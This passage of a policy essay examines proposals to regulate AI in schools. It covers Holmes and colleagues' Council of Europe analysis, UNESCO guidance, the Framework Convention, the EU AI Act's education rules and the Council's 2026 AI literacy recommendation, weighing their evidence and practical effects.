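Of the four cases, only the Swedish one clearly involved AI. Few people would call a fingerprint reader AI. The A-level model was a formula that statisticians had written in advance, and the Baccalaureate's calculation seems to have been similar. Both might count under the broad definition that Holmes and colleagues prefer, since they made predictions that affected people. But none of the four cases involved a teaching tool, so they are better evidence for limits on automated grading and biometric data than for limits on tutoring software.

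### Three open legal questions

Holmes and colleagues end their legal analysis with three questions they consider unanswered:

1. Can a school require children to use an AI system that exploits data about their behaviour for the benefit of the institution, a company or anyone else?
2. If less intrusive methods exist, and some schools manage without sending children's data to an AI company, can AI ever be necessary and proportionate, and therefore lawful?
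3. Must a school respect the objections of parents and children, or can it make a product compulsory?

The second question has the broadest consequences, because a plain "no" would keep nearly all such products out of schools. An interference with a right is necessary only if no milder means would achieve the aim about as well, and proportionate only if the benefit justifies the harm. The Polish authority reasoned this way about the fingerprints.

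Whether AI is necessary depends on how one describes the aim. Teaching fractions does not require an AI product, because a textbook will do. But neither a textbook nor one teacher can give thirty pupils immediate feedback on each step of their work, and a program that reads text aloud to a dyslexic pupil may have no good substitute. So AI can pass the test in some cases, but a school has to name a specific aim and show that the tool achieves it. This makes the weak evidence on learning gains a legal problem too, since it is hard to justify taking a child's data for a benefit nobody has demonstrated.

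The first and third questions are easier to answer in practice than in law. A school can forbid a company to reuse the data. It can also offer families who object a decent alternative, which must be a real lesson if it is to make them any freer than before.

### Who controls the classroom

Voters have some influence over what children learn, through the governments they elect. When a school buys teaching software, the company that made it decides part of what children learn. Holmes and colleagues suggest that this could amount to "privatisation by stealth". They also ask what would happen to a school system that depends on a company if the company went bankrupt or lost interest in the product.

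Holmes and colleagues use the term "AI loyalty" for the question of whose interests a system serves. A tutoring program might keep pupils practising longer than they need because the company wants to show investors high usage, and the pupils would look diligent to their teacher. Holmes and colleagues want to require developers to disclose such conflicts of interest and to put the learner first. This is one of their more practical ideas, because a school can ask how the company makes its money before signing a contract.

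Holmes and his co-authors also write of "AIED colonialism". Investors put about $2 billion into AI education companies in 2020, mostly in the United States, and these companies sell their products around the world. Sometimes a whole region adopts one product. Developers tend to build the tools in English and train them on data from pupils in richer countries, so the predictions may suit other pupils less well. "Colonialism" is a strong word, since a government can refuse to buy, but a poor country with no developers of its own may not have much choice.

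In 2022 Holmes and colleagues thought most AI education companies were still too small to dominate. General-purpose chatbots have made concentration a more pressing concern. The 2025 editorial *Critiquing AI in Education* mentions a $50 million partnership between OpenAI and a group of elite universities.

Holmes and colleagues also ask whether software that teaches each child separately could harm democracy, since children learn from one another how to disagree and take turns. They offer no evidence that this has happened.

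Holmes and his co-authors want parents to have a democratic say in which tools a school buys. In a survey for Nesta, 77% of parents said they were concerned about accountability when schools use AI. But parents disagree with each other, and a majority vote for a program still overrules any family that objects. It might be more useful to publish the contract and the company's evidence early enough for parents to object.

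In their 2025 paper on critical studies, Holmes and colleagues take this political argument further. They argue that AI risks reducing education to learning and learning to a transaction, while strengthening surveillance and market thinking in schools. Their survey of 185 researchers, educators and policy-makers followed an online symposium on critical studies of AI and education, and people interested in such an event are probably critical already. The survey is therefore a good guide to what critics want to study, but not to what teachers in 56 countries think.

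*Critiquing AI in Education* warns that critics who look only at the technology may let education itself "off the hook". Generative AI may have spread so easily because many people already thought of education as something to automate and deliver conveniently. If so, removing the software would leave much of the problem in place.

### Missing teachers and biased humans

Children without a qualified teacher also have a right to education, and they cannot wait until their government has trained enough teachers. A strict rule that only humans may teach would deny them help they could get now. Reiss gives the example of Brazil, where most pupils get only about four hours of teaching a day and millions have registered with the online platform Khan Academy, which evaluations found improved their maths. Holmes and colleagues would rather use AI to support inexperienced teachers, which is sensible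 where such teachers are available. For children who have no teacher, the test of proportionality gives a better answer than the argument from dignity, because some loss of privacy is easier to justify when the alternative is no lesson.

Human judgement is not reliably fair either. Ofqual reproduces figures from a 2005 study by D. Dhillon, who compared about 61,000 A-level results with teachers' estimates. The teachers were right 49% of the time, too generous 36% of the time and too harsh 15% of the time. Boys had done somewhat better than girls at A level in the years before 2020, and Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* shows that the gap narrowed under that year's teacher-based grades. Teachers may have favoured girls, or exams may favour boys, and the grades alone do not show which. Anyone who wants humans to keep doing the grading should compare AI with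 real teachers, who, as Reiss points out, often find it hard to be dispassionate about pupils they know.

Holmes and colleagues cite a survey that complicates their argument. Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues surveyed 304 students at a German university, who rated admissions decisions by algorithms as fairer than decisions by people, in both procedure and results. This does not show that the algorithms were fair, and the students had already been admitted. But if children and students have a right to be heard, as Holmes and colleagues insist, that right also covers those who prefer decisions by algorithms.

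### The case for refusal

Other critics think that Holmes and his co-authors concede too much. The recommendations in the 2022 report assume that AI "in and of itself is not problematic" and that problems come from how people develop and use it. *Refusing Educational Technology* (2026), an essay in *Educational Researcher*, examines the positions people take on generative AI in education, and its subtitle includes the phrase "the problem of critical optimism". It is unclear whether the essay discusses Holmes, but "critical optimism" fits anyone who lists the harms of AI and still hopes to put it to good use.

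The premise is also hard to reconcile with what Holmes and colleagues say elsewhere in the report. If AI is a product of people and institutions, including badly paid data workers, there is no "AI in itself" to judge separately from how companies make it. If the way they make it is wrong, a teacher cannot correct that by using it carefully in a well-planned lesson.

Someone who accepts this argument could still hesitate to refuse every AI product. A small program that a university builds with volunteers' data does not have the same faults as a commercial chatbot. A school that refuses all AI also makes that choice for pupils who need it to read or to follow a lesson in a foreign language, and who may want to use it.

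## From guidance to law at UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO and the Council of Europe have both tried to set conditions for the use of AI in schools, and neither asks schools to refuse it. They began with advice to governments, much of which Holmes co-wrote, and the Council of Europe now plans a legal instrument.

### UNESCO's guidance of 2021 and 2023

Miao, Holmes and colleagues (2021) wrote *AI and education* for education ministries that had little experience with AI. Fengchun Miao headed UNESCO's unit for technology and AI in education, and his and Holmes's two co-authors worked at Beijing Normal University. *AI and education* recommends that governments plan across ministries, adopt rules on ethics and equity, test tools in pilot projects and support local developers. It also calls for "master plans" for using AI in school management, teaching and assessment.

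The UNESCO guidance is hopeful in tone. Its opening summary presents AI as a possible answer to some of the biggest challenges in education, next to a large caption giving the market's expected size, $6 billion by 2024. Miao and colleagues define AI as computer systems with capabilities we usually think of as human, and deliberately avoid the debate about whether machines can be intelligent. A year later, in the Council of Europe report, Holmes and his new co-authors made that debate part of their criticism.

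The two organisations' mandates explain some of the difference. UNESCO coordinates work towards the United Nations' goal of good education for everyone by 2030, so it has reason to ask how AI could help children without a school or a qualified teacher. Its guidance also grew out of the Beijing Consensus, which asked UNESCO to help policy-makers use AI and came from a 2019 conference that UNESCO organised with the Chinese government. The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its members already send nearly all their children to school, so it is more likely to ask how a tool may harm the children who have to use it.

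Other explanations are possible. The Weidong Group, a Chinese company with an online education business, paid for the 2021 guidance. Nothing shows that the company influenced the text, which also warns about inequality and the misuse of personal data. The change of co-authors may matter just as much, since Persson runs Defend Digital Me, a group that campaigns for children's privacy in British schools.

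Miao and Holmes wrote UNESCO's guidance on generative AI in 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They recommend that governments regulate AI companies and train teachers, and that schools check whether a tool is ethical and suits their teaching before they adopt it. They also set a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with a chatbot, and mention calls to raise it to 16. OpenAI's terms already required users to be at least 13, so the limit added no new requirement for the company. It also does little if children can enter a false date of birth, a problem Miao and Holmes leave to each country.

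### A treaty on AI that leaves out education

In 2022 Holmes and colleagues found that the Council of Europe's general work on AI had left out education. They called for closer links between the Council's programmes and for robust regulation before AI tools enter classrooms.

The gap remained in May 2024, when the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI. The treaty obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and leaves each party some choice about how to deal with other companies. In *Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Education*, Havinga, Holmes and Persson (2024) object that the treaty does not specifically mention AI in schools.

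The objection is correct, but the treaty still affects schools. A state school is a public authority, so the general rules apply to it. The parties must also take account of children's particular vulnerabilities, and Article 20 requires them to promote digital literacy among the whole population. These duties are too general to settle whether a head teacher should buy a maths program.

The European Union ratified the treaty in May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

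### The 2024 case for a legal instrument

In September 2023 the education ministers of the Council of Europe's member states welcomed a proposal for a separate legal instrument on AI in education. Havinga and colleagues then prepared the case for it, which has seven steps:

1. AI has spread through education with little public attention, often inside ordinary software such as Microsoft Office. A pupil who uses a small app may not know that it runs on another company's model.
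2. The evidence that these tools work is weak, yet companies make striking claims, for instance that a product detects autism with 96% accuracy.
3. Children and education are special cases, because harm in childhood can last a lifetime and pupils cannot simply leave school.
4. Existing laws address general problems such as privacy and bias, but rarely how they affect children. Developers usually train AI on data about adults, so its predictions may not suit a child.
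5. AI can worsen problems specific to education, such as poor teaching methods, teachers' loss of control and pupils' over-reliance on technology.
6. It will probably widen the gap between rich and poor pupils, and put children with disabilities and speakers of minority languages at a disadvantage.
7. Current policies do not protect learners, teachers and schools enough, so Europe needs a new legal instrument.

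Some of these harms are much better documented than others. The failures of exam-monitoring software are real, but the worry that robots in schools will shape children's values is mostly a guess about the future. For some harms, Havinga and colleagues rely on journalism, including a *Teen Vogue* article on exam surveillance, when research would be better evidence.

Even if the first six steps are right, the seventh does not follow automatically, because governments might be able to solve the problems with the laws they have. In a survey of member states, only one in five said they regulated AI in education, but more than half did not answer the question, so the true share could be higher.

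A separate Council of Europe brief, *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education*, compares three policy options. Voluntary guidelines are quick and flexible, but nobody can enforce them. National laws can fit each country's schools, but companies sell across borders and can choose the most lenient country. A binding international instrument would protect children more evenly, but it would require long negotiations and might face political resistance. The brief recommends the binding instrument. It does not consider enforcing existing law properly and explaining to schools how it applies to AI, which is a strange omission given that Holmes and colleagues complained in 2022 about weak enforcement of data protection law.

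Under these proposals, schools would buy AI tools according to child-safety standards and be accountable for their choices. States would organise independent audits and give pupils a way to complain and obtain redress. Companies would disclose each system's purpose and training data. When one product runs on top of another, the rules would set each company's share of the responsibility. At present, if a teacher finds that an app treats some pupils unfairly, its maker may blame another company's model.

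The most demanding proposal would bar any AI technology from schools without robust independent evidence, "at scale", that it is effective and safe. Taken literally, this is circular, because gathering such evidence requires many schools to use the tool. The rule would need an exception for trials, perhaps in stages as in medicine. It would also need a threshold, since "any AI-enabled technology" includes the grammar checker in a word processor.

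### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding law in its 27 member states. It classifies four uses in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
- assessing what level of education suits a person
- detecting cheating in exams

The second item probably covers the tutoring program that decides when a girl has mastered common denominators, but it does not cover every chatbot she might ask for help.

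The makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. Schools must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor how the system works and inform the pupils it affects. State schools must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The monitoring duty answers one of Havinga and colleagues' complaints, that schools don't have to monitor a product over its lifetime. Their paper was published in October 2024 but cites article numbers from drafts of the Act, so some of its criticism was already out of date.

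Since 2 February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Havinga and colleagues feared that the exception would defeat the ban, because companies market these products as help with mental health or security. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interpreted the exception narrowly, but it also limited the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that searches pupils' typed messages for signs of distress. Havinga and colleagues were right that intrusive monitoring could continue, but the main reason is the limit to biometric data rather than the exception.

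The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest and weakening the Act's duty on AI literacy. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules' original start date. According to the think tank interface, organisations that supply or use AI no longer have to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, only to "support the development" of it. If the regulation also postpones the high-risk rules, as its timing suggests, schools will have to wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's most useful protections.

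### Whether schools need another set of rules

Havinga and colleagues report that the British government thought existing law already covered the effects of AI. This view has some merit. Data protection and equality law apply to a maths program even though they weren't written for one, and the Swedish authority needed no special law to fine a school for using face recognition. If regulators lack the staff to enforce existing law, they will not enforce new rules either.

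New rules also have drawbacks. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with data protection law, the AI Act and a further instrument, while a university that gives away a reading aid for dyslexic pupils might stop offering it. Strict rules can also hurt the pupils they are supposed to protect. Havinga and colleagues themselves give the example of eye tracking, which is intrusive when a company uses it to profile a class but may be the only way for some disabled pupils to use a computer.

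Havinga and colleagues answer the concern that regulation would hold back innovation by pointing out that the pharmaceutical industry is both heavily regulated and very innovative. The comparison is weak because drug companies can recover the cost of approval through patents and high prices, whereas school software is cheap. Their better argument is that rules differ between countries. In an industry survey, almost 65% of European education technology companies said they had considered leaving Europe, which Havinga and colleagues attribute to fragmented regulation. A single licence, valid in every member state, would save companies from repeating the same approval. But governments would have to agree to accept one another's licences, and many are protective of their control over schools.

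The AI Act still leaves two gaps that a new instrument could fill. Nineteen of the Council of Europe's 46 members, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine, are outside the EU. The Act also does not require anyone to show that a teaching tool helps pupils learn, so a company could comply with every rule on data, documentation and oversight and still sell a program that teaches nothing. A short instrument on evidence and responsibility would therefore add more than a long one that repeats data protection law.

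### The expert committee

EDU-IA, the committee in charge of the work on the instrument, has 15 members, whom governments appoint. They first met on 14 and 15 January 2026 and elected Daniela Hau of Luxembourg as chair, according to the Council of Europe's *First Meeting of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out four tasks:

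| Task | Original deadline |
|---|---|
| Toolbox of policies for teaching and learning about AI | 31 March 2026 |
| European framework for evaluating educational technology | 31 December 2026 |
| Proposal for a legal instrument on AI in education | 31 December 2026 |
| Draft guidelines on education data and analytics | 31 December 2027 |

These dates are no longer reliable. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting* (2026), the steering committee above EDU-IA approved a revised work plan in March 2026, with final outputs expected in November 2027. The report does not specify which deadlines moved. The committee's resources are modest, with two meetings a year, a meeting budget of €57,000 and two half-time staff posts.

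The committee's third task, to apply the provisions of the Framework Convention to education, is narrower than what Havinga and colleagues had in mind. It could mean anything from a new treaty to a guide for interpreting the existing one. The Riga Graduate School of Law (RGSL), where the principal drafter works, describes an attempt to protect learners, teachers' autonomy and parents' involvement without preventing responsible uses of AI. It adds that governments still have to approve the instrument's final form and content, so the preference for a binding instrument remains a recommendation.

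Havinga wrote an earlier paper for the Council of Europe on how Europe could review AI products for education. The evaluation framework may be more useful to schools than a treaty in the short term, because a head teacher could use a good public evaluation as soon as it came out, whereas a treaty needs ratification and then national laws. But companies with weak products can ignore the evaluations unless governments tie purchasing to the results.

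Education ministers were due to meet in Podgorica on 3 and 4 December 2026, where they would have another chance to give the work political support. The Council of Europe's *Empowering educators for a democratic Europe in the digital age* (2026), written before the meeting, announced a resolution on priorities for 2027 to 2030.

### AI literacy, from two dimensions to three

Governments have already adopted one part of this programme, a recommendation on AI literacy. The Council of Europe announced it on 4 September 2026, after its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, approved it in Monaco. In the recommendation, the Committee sets out 22 principles and asks governments to promote AI literacy in schools and in society at large, with training for teachers in particular.

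The Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026) summarises a model of AI literacy with three dimensions. The technological dimension covers how AI systems work, the practical dimension covers using them safely and effectively, and the human dimension covers their effects on people, society and the environment. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for help with a history essay. She needs the technological dimension to understand why it might invent a source, and the practical dimension to check the source. The human dimension includes whether she still learns to build an argument herself. This dimension has priority, but teachers should not treat any of the three in isolation.

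The 2022 report by Holmes and colleagues had only the technological and human dimensions, and Havinga and colleagues still used those two in October 2024. Holmes's *Discussion paper on Draft Recommendation on AI literacy*, from February 2025, includes the practical dimension. Holmes notes that a huge number of courses now teach people to use generative AI, often by writing prompts, but rarely explain how it works or how it affects human rights. Adding the practical dimension gives such courses a place but makes clear that they are incomplete. Busy schools may still teach only prompt writing.

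Holmes also prefers "awareness" to "competences". He argues that few people need to be able to write an algorithm, but everyone needs a rough idea of how algorithms work and what they can do to people. This is sensible for most citizens, although awareness is hard to measure. The Council of Europe's *A three-dimensional AI literacy framework* concedes that a list of competences would give schools clearer goals and make assessment easier, but rejects such a list as too technical and too quick to go out of date.

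The same objection applies to parts of the recommendation. One of its principles is that AI is "unable to truly think, understand or reason like humans". Holmes shares this philosophical position, but others dispute it, and teachers may have trouble defending it to pupils who watch a chatbot solve problems that the pupils can't. The warning that AI makes mistakes is enough to justify checking its answers. Within five years, governments are to review how they have carried out the recommendation, but five years is a long time in this field.

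### Holmes's influence and the rules that bind

Holmes supplied the recommendation's reference model. He proposed its three dimensions in February 2025 as the foundation for the text, a Council of Europe brief endorsed them, and the Committee of Ministers adopted them. He also wrote guidelines on the human dimension with Persson, Ron Salaj and Ilkka Tuomi. But the emphasis on rights was part of the job, since he was a consultant for an organisation whose purpose is to defend human rights, and his paper quotes an existing assignment to include the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

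His influence on the planned legal instrument is also partly documented. According to the Council of Europe's account of its October 2022 conference, speakers built on the needs listed in the report he wrote with colleagues, and participants welcomed the start of work towards an instrument. He then co-wrote the preparatory study, though it is not yet clear how much of it will survive in the draft. The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions and its rules on automated grading resemble his demands, but many researchers and campaigners made similar ones, so the resemblance alone does not show that EU lawmakers took anything from him.

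The rules that bind a state school in France in December 2026 are data protection law, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions and its weakened duty to support staff's AI literacy. A school in England must follow British data protection law, but the AI Act does not normally apply to it. Both countries are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither school has to follow the UNESCO guidance, and their governments are free to ignore the recommendation on AI literacy. Once it is in force, the Framework Convention creates duties for governments that ratify it, but they would still have to turn those duties into rules a school can apply.
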